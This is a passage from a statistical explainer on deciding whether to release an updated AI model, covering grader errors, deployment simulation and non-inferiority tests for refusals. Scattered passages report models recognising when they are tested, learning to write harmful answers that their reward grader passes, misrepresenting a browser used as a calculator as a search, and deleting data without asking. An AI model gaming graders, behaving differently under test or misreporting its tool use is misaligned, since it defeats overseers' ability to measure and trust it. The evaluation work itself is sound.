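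Testing more prompts does not correct for the grader's errors. With 200,000 harmful prompts and the same proportions, the paired interval for the harm change would narrow to between −2.09 and −1.91. If the true change were −1.2, the interval would exclude it.

### Evidence that errors differ between models

A grader's error rates may differ even between two versions of one model. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared graders' errors across coding agents, whose work can be checked by running software tests. Three language models graded the solutions of 35 agents to 250 programming tasks. On the same tasks, they accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed solutions from the weaker half. This difference would favour a candidate that is more capable than the incumbent.

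Li also compared 20 pairs of successive versions, giving 60 grader-pair combinations. The grader's errors differed detectably between the two versions in 32 of the 60 (53%), compared with about 1% in simulations where errors depended only on the task and the true outcome. In eight of the 60, the grader's results showed a clear improvement that the software tests could not confirm. The tests also showed an improvement in six of these eight, though not a clear one, so the graders were mostly overconfident about the size of a gain.

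In one customer-service comparison, the grader reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-4o's completion rate on retail tasks was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol's grading put it 17.8 points higher. Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade. GPT-6 Sol often cited this rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations, while the benchmark checked only the final state of the database. The grader's stricter standard therefore lowered Claude's score more than GPT-4o's. These graders judged success instead of harm and were much less accurate than the one in our example, so the errors may differ in size on safety tests.

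However, safety graders do react to style. *Know Thy Judge* reports that small changes, such as to an answer's style, can shift a grader's error by up to 0.24. Lim, Choi and Kim specify in *Reliable to Expressive* that this error is the share of harmful answers the grader misses. If the candidate's style lowered the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.66, the candidate's corrected harmful-response rate would be 3.1% instead of 2.3%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual checks on safety graders for ignoring such differences in how models write.

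Training can make the problem worse if the developer uses the same grader to reward the model and to test it. The model may learn to write harmful answers that the grader passes, and the test will then miss them. To catch this, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) adds a second grader and has two people label 200 responses from the last 50 training steps. According to the paper, a second grader similar to the first can miss the same harmful answers.

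### How much the choice of grader matters

*SURE*, a release procedure that Han, Jung and Lee presented at the ICML conference in 2026, makes the grader part of the release rule. The developer fixes the safety prompts and declares in advance which grader it will use and how. An exact test on the paired counts then determines whether to release the update, block it or escalate. When Han and colleagues applied the test to 10 pairs of models with 12 grader set-ups each, it rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations.

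The choice of statistical test hardly mattered, since alternative paired tests agreed with the exact test in 95 of 96 comparisons. Between 0 and 11 of the 12 grader set-ups blocked an update, depending on the pair. Some of that variation must reflect real differences between the pairs, because some updates are worse than others. But whenever one set-up blocked an update, at least one other did not, so a developer that picked its grader after seeing the results could often have chosen whether the update was blocked.

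Five people labelled 300 cases without knowing the graders' verdicts. Their labels showed that some set-ups gave consistent but uninformative results. For example, a grader that passed every answer would give the same result on every run and never block anything, so repeating a test cannot show that its grader is accurate.

Clear instructions may not fix a poor grader. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models changed definitions of safety and found that the models seldom revised their verdicts when the new definition conflicted with their existing judgments. A developer that decides to count partial help as harmless needs to check that its grader does so.

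### Correcting the change with human labels

The human check that takes the least work is to reread the answers that the grader flagged. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2's failures on self-harm images, found false alarms and concluded that the model met its safety requirements for launch. Google also has people review flagged losses. In our example, rereading the candidate's 80 flagged answers would remove 39 false alarms and cut its rate to about 2%. Both models need the same review, because comparing that rate with the incumbent's unreviewed 6% would make the improvement look like almost 4 points instead of the true 2.3.

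Rereading all 200 flagged answers would fix most of the error in the example, but it would miss harmful answers that the grader didn't flag. Finding those requires checking many unflagged answers. Even if people checked 500 of the candidate's unflagged answers and found no harm, the true rate of harmful answers among all its unflagged answers could still be as high as 0.6%, about a quarter of the candidate's corrected rate.

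Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random sample of human labels to correct both kinds of error. For a comparison of two models, people label both answers to each sampled prompt. The later version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls PPI++ then gives:

corrected change = H + λ × (G_all − G_labelled)

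H is the change according to people, G_all is the grader's change on the large set of prompts, and G_labelled is the grader's change on the prompts that people labelled. The two grader terms estimate the same quantity, so their difference averages zero over repeated samples, whatever mistakes the grader makes. Including this difference adjusts for chance in which prompts were labelled. If those prompts happened to favour the candidate, the grader's results will usually favour it more on them than on the large set. The weight λ is chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. For a useless grader, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

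Suppose the developer draws another 500 harmful prompts from the same source. The grader flags only the incumbent's answer on 15 of them and only the candidate's on 5. People agree with the grader on 8 of the 15 and 4 of the 5, and they find one more prompt on which only the incumbent's answer is harmful.

| Method | Harm change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 2,000 prompts | −2.0 | −2.87 to −1.13 |
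| People alone, 500 prompts | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | −1.0 | −2.5 to +0.5 |
| Both, with the best λ (0.48) | −1.0 | −2.1 to +0.1 |

The correction halves the estimated improvement and widens the interval until it just includes zero. The grader's interval is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty about the grader's mistakes. The corrected intervals are also rough, because people see a difference on only 13 prompts.

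The grader still saves some labelling, since the best combination of its scores and human labels gives a narrower interval than human labels alone. But the saving is often small. With 80 labelled coding tasks, Li found that PPI++, a method for combining the two, narrowed the interval by about 5%. In a similar test on web agents, it narrowed the interval by 13%. The comparison depends on the few tasks where the two versions of the model differ, and Li's graders were less accurate on those tasks.

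To save labels, a developer might estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the incumbent's answers and reuse them for the candidate. In our example, if the developer assumes a specificity of 0.98 on the candidate's answers when it is really 0.99, the corrected estimate of the harm change is −2.3. The true change is −1.2, so the uncorrected estimate of −2.0 was closer. The formula divides the gap between the assumed and true error rates by Youden's index, so the resulting error is much larger when the grader is weak. In Li's coding comparisons, where that index was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

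Fiedler shows that correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates can strengthen a wrong conclusion. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. The grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Fiedler advises developers to report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model and to make weaker claims when these are poor or differ between the models.

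Human labels have errors too. In one of Li's datasets, two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the cases both had labelled. The correction moves the estimate towards what the human labellers would have found, so the corrected estimate still contains any bias they share.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

A developer may also want to show that the candidate's harmful-response rate is below some fixed limit, whatever the incumbent's rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt this test to an imperfect grader. They first translate the limit into the share of answers that the grader would flag if the true rate were exactly at the limit:

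L′ = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × L

For a limit L of 5% and our grader, L′ is 6.4%. They then lower this figure to allow for chance, including uncertainty about the grader itself:

cutoff = L′ − 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ )

Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless answers that people labelled. n is the number of answers that only the grader labelled. The developer certifies the model if the flagged share is below the cutoff. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of certifying a model that is over the limit to about 5%.

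With 2,000 graded answers and the grader's error rates known exactly, the cutoff for the share of answers flagged as harmful would be 5.5%. With 50 harmful and 500 harmless answers to calibrate the grader, the cutoff is 5.0%, and the candidate passes because the grader flagged 4.0% of its answers. With only 10 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the cutoff drops to 3.9% and the same candidate fails. Estimating sensitivity well requires labeling many answers because harmful ones are rare. At a true rate of 2.3%, people would have to label about 2,200 random answers to find 50 harmful ones.

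With that many human labels, the developer might not need the grader. Feng and colleagues work out when their test is more likely to certify a safe model than a test that uses the same human labels alone. The grader has to be more accurate when failures are rarer. For a true rate of 2.3%, a limit of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.90, their condition requires a specificity of about 0.992. Our grader's specificity is 0.98, so using it would be worse than using the human labels directly. In their experiments, which included toxic comments and answers from a small chatbot, prediction-powered methods also usually certified safe models more often than their test did. They accept this because their test shows how a grader's sensitivity and specificity affect the result, which helps a developer choose a better grader. They advise choosing the grader on separate data, since picking the one that looks best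 on the calibration answers would make false certification more likely.

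## From test prompts to real use

Even with perfect grading, the example's rates of 6% and 4% describe only the developer's own harmful prompts. Users send a different mix of requests, and developers often choose test prompts because they are hard. OpenAI builds its main test of disallowed content around real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

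A hard test can also mismeasure the change between models. In August 2026, OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with the ChatGPT model it would replace, using simulated users who pressed each model in long conversations about self-harm. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), online experiments showed no such increase, and the company said it would investigate the disparity.

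Testing on prompts that earlier models failed puts the incumbent at a disadvantage. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to break its past models. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, withstood 97.3%. Better training explains some of this gap, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that low scores for the older models were to be expected. If the developer in our example had collected its harmful prompts from the incumbent's failures, part of the two-point improvement would come from the choice of prompts.

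Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations.

### Refusals and harmful answers per million requests

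Suppose that a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 50,000 that are sensitive but legitimate, and that both changes carry over exactly to real use. The harm change of −2.0 points then means 20 fewer harmful responses, and the refusal change of +0.8 points means 400 more refusals. The candidate adds 20 refusals for each harmful response it avoids. In general:

refusals per harmful response avoided = (refusal change × legitimate requests) / (−harm change × harmful requests)

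The ratio depends heavily on prevalence, as the table shows for the same two test results:

| Harmful requests per million | Sensitive legitimate requests per million | Fewer harmful responses | More refusals | Refusals per harmful response avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2 | 400 | 200 |

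The same candidate could therefore suit a service that attracts a lot of misuse but be a poor choice for one that schools use, depending on the exchange rate the developer chooses.

Sampling error makes the ratio uncertain even when the developer knows the prevalence exactly. With 1,000 harmful and 50,000 legitimate requests, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 4 to 46, calculated with Fieller's method, a standard formula for the ratio of two noisy estimates. Grader errors that are the same for both models and both kinds of prompt leave the ratio at 20, because they shrink both changes by the same proportion.

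The developer also has to estimate the prevalence of harmful requests. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain about 100 harmful ones, though the count would usually vary between 80 and 120 by chance. The program that sorts the requests can introduce a larger error. If it misclassified 1% of legitimate requests as harmful, it would add about 1,000 false alarms to the 100 real cases, and the estimated prevalence would be about 11 times the true value.

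The calculation also assumes that the candidate treats the other 949,000 requests the same way the incumbent does. This assumption is untested because the test contains no ordinary requests. If the refusal rate on them rose by 0.05 percentage points, users would meet another 475 refusals, more than the 400 on sensitive subjects.

### Separating harms by severity

Because a single count gives every harmful answer the same weight, a developer may prefer to sort harmful requests into severity classes, measure the change in each, and multiply it by how often users send requests of that class. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 harmful test prompts concern severe harms, and the prompts on which the models differ divide like this:

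| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Only the incumbent gives a harmful answer | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Only the candidate gives a harmful answer | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Harm change, in points | +1.5 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Harmful requests per million in use | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Change in harmful responses per million | +0.3 | −28.2 | −27.9 |

Severe requests make up a fifth of the test but only a fiftieth of the harmful requests in use. Adjusting for this raises the number of harmful responses the candidate avoids from 20 to 28 per million requests. But the candidate also gives severe answers more often, so total harm rises slightly if the developer considers one severe answer as bad as 100 mild ones.

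The evidence on severe harms is weak because it comes from ten prompts. If the models were equally safe on severe requests, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would still occur by chance 11% of the time. The developer can use severity classes to see where it needs more prompts.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer that already runs a chatbot can avoid the conversion by testing the candidate on a random sample of what users actually sent. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It piloted the method for a release in March 2026, mainly as a check for large regressions, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains. The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

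1. Take recent conversations with the incumbent, remove identifying details, and pick user messages at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the incumbent's reply.
3. Have the candidate write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Then fix the grader's instructions for each category and have it label every reply. The share it flags is the predicted prevalence.
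5. After release, run the same graders on the candidate's real conversations and compare the results with the predictions.

The sample contains harmful, sensitive and ordinary requests in the proportions users sent them, so the flagged share is already a rate per reply. OpenAI has used the method to forecast disallowed content and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. A developer could also count unnecessary refusals in the same sample, since the method works for any property of a reply that a grader can label.

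The grader needs a much higher specificity in real use than on a set of harmful prompts. If 50 replies in 100,000 break a rule, a grader with a specificity of 98% would wrongly flag about 2,000 others. A grader can flag as few as 0.05% of all replies only if its specificity is at least 99.95%, and even then many of the flags could be false.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They express each error as a ratio, so a forecast of 15 violations per 100,000 is off by a factor of 1.5 if the true figure is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was also a factor of 1.5. In our example, the harmful-response rate fell by the same factor, so a typical forecasting error would be as large as the improvement.

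The simulation was better at predicting direction. Among categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it correctly predicted a rise or a fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's hard prompts on the categories that both methods covered. However, a developer learns only after the release which categories changed that much.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes and compared them with a simple guess that every rate would stay the same. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It tended to be more accurate than the simple guess where rates had changed a lot, and less accurate where they had not. Across all the forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, the correlation can be high without predicting any change, because some kinds of misbehaviour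 are much more common than others in every release.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. To explain such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the replays with the originals. Differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved, explained most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

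### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both models and compared the two simulations. Any error that multiplies both models' rates by the same factor cancels in this comparison. For each category, the company used a two-sided Fisher exact test, which calculates how often chance would divide the same total number of violations between the models at least as unevenly. It counted a change as significant if this probability was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories.

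Two categories met the significance threshold of 0.1. Predicted violations of the sexual-content policy rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and those in mental health conversations fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Neither result is strong evidence, because this threshold produces about one false alarm for every ten categories that have not changed. If each model had produced 100,000 replies, for example, the sexual-content rates would correspond to 50 and 70 violations, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Fisher's test also ignores the pairing of replies, which could have made the comparison more precise.

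On the hard prompts, the share of sexual-content violations had fallen slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, so that test did not show the predicted rise. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the test was also about 75 times the rate forecast for real use.

OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The median error was 1.2-fold, and larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance has more effect. The company concluded that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk, because the absolute rate remained low. The rise amounts to 200 more violations per million replies, before any separate safeguards block them.

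OpenAI could not complete the final step of the method, checking forecasts against real use, for the previous release. It had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer compare its published forecast for GPT-5.5 with the real rates.

### Use in the GPT-6 releases

For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI applied the simulation to its employees' coding tasks and used hard prompts to test for disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise list safety tests that use hard prompts for disallowed content, but list no forecast of how common that content will be.

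The coding simulation shows why severe flags need to be counted separately. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 tasks, and a monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4. Flags at levels 1 and 2 affected 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra thus had more than 200 mild flags for each severe one, so even doubling its severe flags would barely change a combined total.

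Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so the improvement does not depend on those tasks.

### How users and attackers respond

Both the conversion and the simulation treat each request as fixed, but people react to the answers they get. Some users rephrase a refused question. If half of the 400 extra refusals led to a second attempt and half of those attempts succeeded, 300 users would still have no answer. Other users leave, and the developer loses their later requests too. Those requests never appear in the records, so a sample of past conversations under-represents legitimate subjects that the incumbent already refuses.

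Attackers have more reason to try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once 46% of the time against the incumbent (6% per attempt) and 34% of the time against the candidate (4% per attempt). With 50 attempts, the figures would be 95% and 87%, so cutting the success rate per attempt by a third protects little against a persistent attacker. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so OpenAI runs a separate jailbreak test in which attackers adapt over several turns and a model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

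Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This may hold for typical users but not for attackers, who make up little of the traffic. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and anyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and people planning misuse may be more likely to be excluded.

Traffic changes when a new model can do more or a product adds tools. To see how much old conversations distort a forecast, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, so outside researchers can learn something from public data.

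### Harms too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If the sample contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about three per million, or 3,000 in a billion conversations.

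In the example with severity classes, a million requests contain only 20 severe harmful ones, so the developer would have to replay about 20 million requests to see 400 severe cases, the number in its test set. A hard test set is a more practical way to measure how often the model fails on such requests, but the developer then has to estimate separately how often people make them.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. If the developer samples conversations about weapons at 50 times the normal rate, each failure it finds there counts as one-fiftieth of a failure in the overall estimate. This method gives a more precise estimate from the same number of replies, but it can't reveal failures that occur only on requests users have never made.

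## Rules that set a limit for each rate

A developer can turn the two changes into one decision by setting a limit for each. In the invented example, the developer wants harmful answers to fall, so it sets the limit for the harm change at zero. It will accept some extra refusals, so it sets the limit for the refusal change at a margin, M, above zero. An estimate can land on the right side of a limit by luck, so the rule uses one-sided 95% bounds, which lie 1.645 standard errors above and below the estimate:

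- release if the upper bound of the harm change is below zero and the upper bound of the refusal change is below M
- hold if the lower bound of the harm change is above zero or the lower bound of the refusal change is above M
- undecided in all other cases

Statisticians call the refusal part a non-inferiority test, because it requires evidence that any worsening is smaller than the margin. The harm part is stricter and requires evidence of an improvement.

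| In percentage points | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm change | −2.0 | −2.73 | −1.27 |
| Refusal change | +0.8 | +0.26 | +1.34 |

The harm part passes easily. With a margin of 1.0 points for refusals, the result is undecided, because the true rise in refusals could plausibly lie on either side of the limit. With a margin of 1.5 the decision is to release, and with a margin of 0.2 it is to hold. These bounds assume correct labels and independent prompts. If the 2,000 legitimate prompts were 200 requests in ten versions each, with the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the upper bound for refusals would rise to 1.85 points, and the result would be undecided even with a margin of 1.5.

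### Why each test can use the 5% level

Our rule requires a candidate to pass both tests, so each test can be run at the 5% level without correction, and the risk of a false pass stays at 5%. A stricter level would be needed if passing either test were enough, because a candidate would then have two chances to pass by luck. If the two tests were independent, a candidate exactly at both limits would pass at least one of them almost 10% of the time.

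To see why, call a release wrong if the true harm change is zero or more, or if the true refusal change is M or more. Suppose the harm change is the problem. A 95% upper bound falls below the true value at most 5% of the time. The true value here is at least zero, so the bound falls below zero at most 5% of the time. Release requires this to happen and the refusal test to pass as well, which can't be more likely than the first event alone. The same argument applies if refusals are the problem. In symbols:

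P(release) = P(both tests pass) ≤ the smaller of P(harm test passes) and P(refusal test passes) ≤ 5%

The argument doesn't require the two tests to be independent. Statisticians call a rule that requires passing every test an intersection-union test. Roger Berger published the general result in 1982 for acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts a batch of goods only if it meets every standard. The risk of wrongly passing a candidate is often far below 5%. A candidate exactly at both limits would pass two independent tests only 0.25% of the time. The risk reaches 5% when one change is exactly at its limit and the other is almost certain to pass, as the harm change is in our example.

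The 5% is the chance that a given bad candidate is released. The share of releases that are bad can differ from 5% because it also depends on how many bad candidates the developer tests.

The music streaming company Spotify uses a similar rule for A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove the same bound for any number of "guardrail" metrics, which must not worsen by more than a margin. Spotify ships a change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail passes. Success metrics do need a stricter significance level if there are several, because an improvement in any one is enough to meet the success requirement.

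Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric gets significantly worse, even within its margin. Refusals rose significantly in our example, so with a margin of 1.5 this condition would change the outcome and block the candidate. It makes sense when a company expects no loss and wants to know about any that occurs. When a developer has agreed to accept some extra refusals in exchange for safety, the condition defeats the purpose of the margin, because a large enough test would detect any true rise, however small, and the rule would then block the release.

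### How often a good candidate passes

Requiring both tests to pass makes it harder to release a good candidate. Schultzberg and colleagues give the example of ten independent guardrails, each with an 80% chance of passing when nothing is wrong. All ten pass less than 11% of the time. They restore an overall chance of 80% by dividing the permitted 20% failure rate among the tests. With one success metric and one guardrail, each test then needs a 90% chance of passing, which requires about 39% more prompts than an 80% chance does.

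The developer doesn't have to divide the allowance equally. If the true harm change is −2.0 points, the harm test passes 99.8% of the time with the existing 2,000 prompts, so the refusal test can use nearly the whole allowance.

For refusals, the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. With a margin of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.331, it must be below 0.46. If the true rise is 0.3, the estimate meets this condition about 68% of the time. The table gives the chance of each outcome for other true rises, with the harm change still at −2.0:

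| True rise in refusals, in points | Release | Undecided | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 84% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

A candidate whose refusals rise by 0.8 points is within the limit, but the rule releases it only 15% of the time. The table keeps the standard error fixed, but the standard error would usually grow with the true rise because the models would differ on more prompts.

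The number of legitimate prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × v / (M − true rise)²

Here v is the variance of the difference on a single prompt, about 0.022 in the example, and changes are written as fractions, so one point is 0.01. The 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. A true rise of 0.3 points requires about 2,800 prompts, and a true rise of 0.8 points requires about 34,000. The second number is larger because the gap between the margin and the true rise shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 points, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that gap.

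The developer doesn't know the true rise, so it has to plan for a plausible one, perhaps based on earlier checkpoints. It should also choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts after each undecided result gives a bad candidate more chances to pass.

### A rise that is not significant

Releasing the candidate whenever refusals show no statistically significant rise reverses the burden of proof. A result is not significant when its interval includes zero, which happens easily in a small test. If the developer had used only 500 legitimate prompts and seen the same proportions, the 95% interval for the refusal change would run from −0.50 to +2.10 points. The rise would no longer be significant, although refusals could have risen by two points. A non-inferiority test would return "undecided" on these data, but the significance rule would allow release, so a developer could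 improve its candidate's chances by testing less.

Anthropic reported a result of this kind for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous content in a model's inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version designed to block chemical weapons content and found that it raised the share of blocked jailbreak attempts from 14% to more than 95%. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this increase as "not statistically significant".

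The error bars are calculated as if the two refusal rates came from separate samples. The width of an unpaired interval like this depends on how often the model refuses without the classifiers. For example, if that rate were 2%, the interval for the rise would be −0.19 to +0.95 percentage points, which includes zero.

A paired calculation could give a different answer. In a related test on chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on answers the model had already written, so the classifiers could add refusals but never remove one. If the test on 5,000 conversations worked the same way, the rise of 0.38 points means that the classifiers blocked 19 conversations that the model alone would have answered. If the system with classifiers were no more likely to refuse than the model alone, 19 added refusals and none removed would be about as likely as 19 heads in a row. The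 exact 95% interval for the rise is 0.23 to 0.59 points.

Refusals therefore almost certainly rose, but the exact one-sided upper bound on the increase is 0.56 points, so the result would pass with a margin of 1.0 points and be undecided with a margin of 0.5. The researchers used a limit similar to the smaller margin when they set the classifiers' thresholds. They required that false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat rise by no more than 0.5 points, but they applied this limit to the measured rate instead of an upper bound.

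Anthropic later listed the 0.38-point rise among the system's trade-offs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which flagged 0.05% of production queries in a trial from December 2025 to January 2026. A newly trained system of the older type refused 0.073%, so most of the fall from 0.38% seems to have come from something other than the new design.

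The successor's security results also show that a better rate can rest on little evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older type. The rate fell by almost three quarters. But if the two systems were equally easy to break and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities came from the new one. On this measure alone, our rule would return "undecided" for harm. The researchers also had other evidence, such as the fact that no one found a universal jailbreak for the new system, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

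### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a new drug has some other advantage over the standard one and needs to be nearly as effective. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) gives US guidance on trials that test whether it is. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also covers non-inferiority of risk profiles, which is closer to the question of whether a safer model refuses too often.

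According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, regulators want companies to set the margin at the smaller of two limits. The first preserves part of the standard drug's benefit, typically at least half. The second is the largest loss doctors would accept, given the new drug's advantages. If the standard drug cures 20 more patients in a hundred than a placebo, preserving half of that benefit makes the first limit 10 patients. If doctors would accept losing only five, the margin is five.

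A developer could set the margin in the same way. Suppose earlier training had cut the over-refusal rate from 5% to the incumbent's 3%. Preserving half of that gain would allow a margin of 1.0 percentage point. If 50,000 of every million requests are sensitive but legitimate, a rise of that size would add 500 refusals per million requests. If the developer would accept only 300, the margin should be 0.6 points.

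The same percentage-point rise in refusals means something different on another set of prompts. The 0.38-point rise for the Constitutional Classifiers applied to all traffic, so it means 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. The 0.8-point rise in our example applies only to sensitive legitimate requests, so it means 400 more refusals per million requests overall. A margin of 1.0 point could therefore be reasonable for a test on sensitive requests but very loose for a test on ordinary traffic.

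The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results. In the example, a developer who already knows that the upper bound is 1.34 can get the model released by choosing a margin of 1.5 and justifying it afterwards. If the developer always picked a margin just above the bound, every candidate would pass the refusal test and the 5% guarantee would not hold. The developer has to choose the grader in advance for the same reason, and the SURE procedure fixes that choice in advance too.

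Fixing the margin early doesn't guarantee that it is sensible. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* warns that companies may set wide margins to avoid the time and expense of huge trials. AI developers have the same incentive. If they expect a true rise of 0.8, widening the margin from 1.0 to 1.5 cuts the number of prompts needed from 34,000 to about 2,800. The margin should depend on how much harm the extra refusals do, not on the cost of testing.

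Even a well-chosen margin doesn't account for the size of the safety benefit. With enough prompts, a candidate that cuts harmful answers by 0.1 points and raises refusals by 0.9 would pass a margin of 1.0, while one that cuts harmful answers by 5 points and raises refusals by 1.1 would fail. A developer can require a minimum safety gain by setting the harm limit below zero. In the example, the harm bound of −1.27 would pass a limit of −1.0. But the rule would still not count gains beyond that limit.

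### Tests that miss a difference

A poor test makes non-inferiority easier to show. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, points out that a trial that can't tell an effective drug from an ineffective one will usually fail to show that a new drug is better. In a non-inferiority trial, the same weakness can produce a false success by making the two drugs look alike.

If the grader in our example makes the same errors on both models, it shrinks both measured changes to 0.88 of their true size. An improvement in harm then looks smaller, which makes the harm test stricter. A rise in refusals also looks smaller, which makes the refusal test too lenient. A true rise of 1.0 would appear as 0.88 on average, and the chance of wrongly passing the 1.0 margin would increase from 5% to about 10%. The developer can correct for this by comparing the bound with a margin of 0.88 instead.

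Drug trials have a similar problem when patients don't stick to their assigned treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Anything that makes the groups more alike raises that chance. In a model test, the cause could be a fault that sends some of the candidate's prompts to the incumbent, or an outside filter that blocks prompts before either model sees them.

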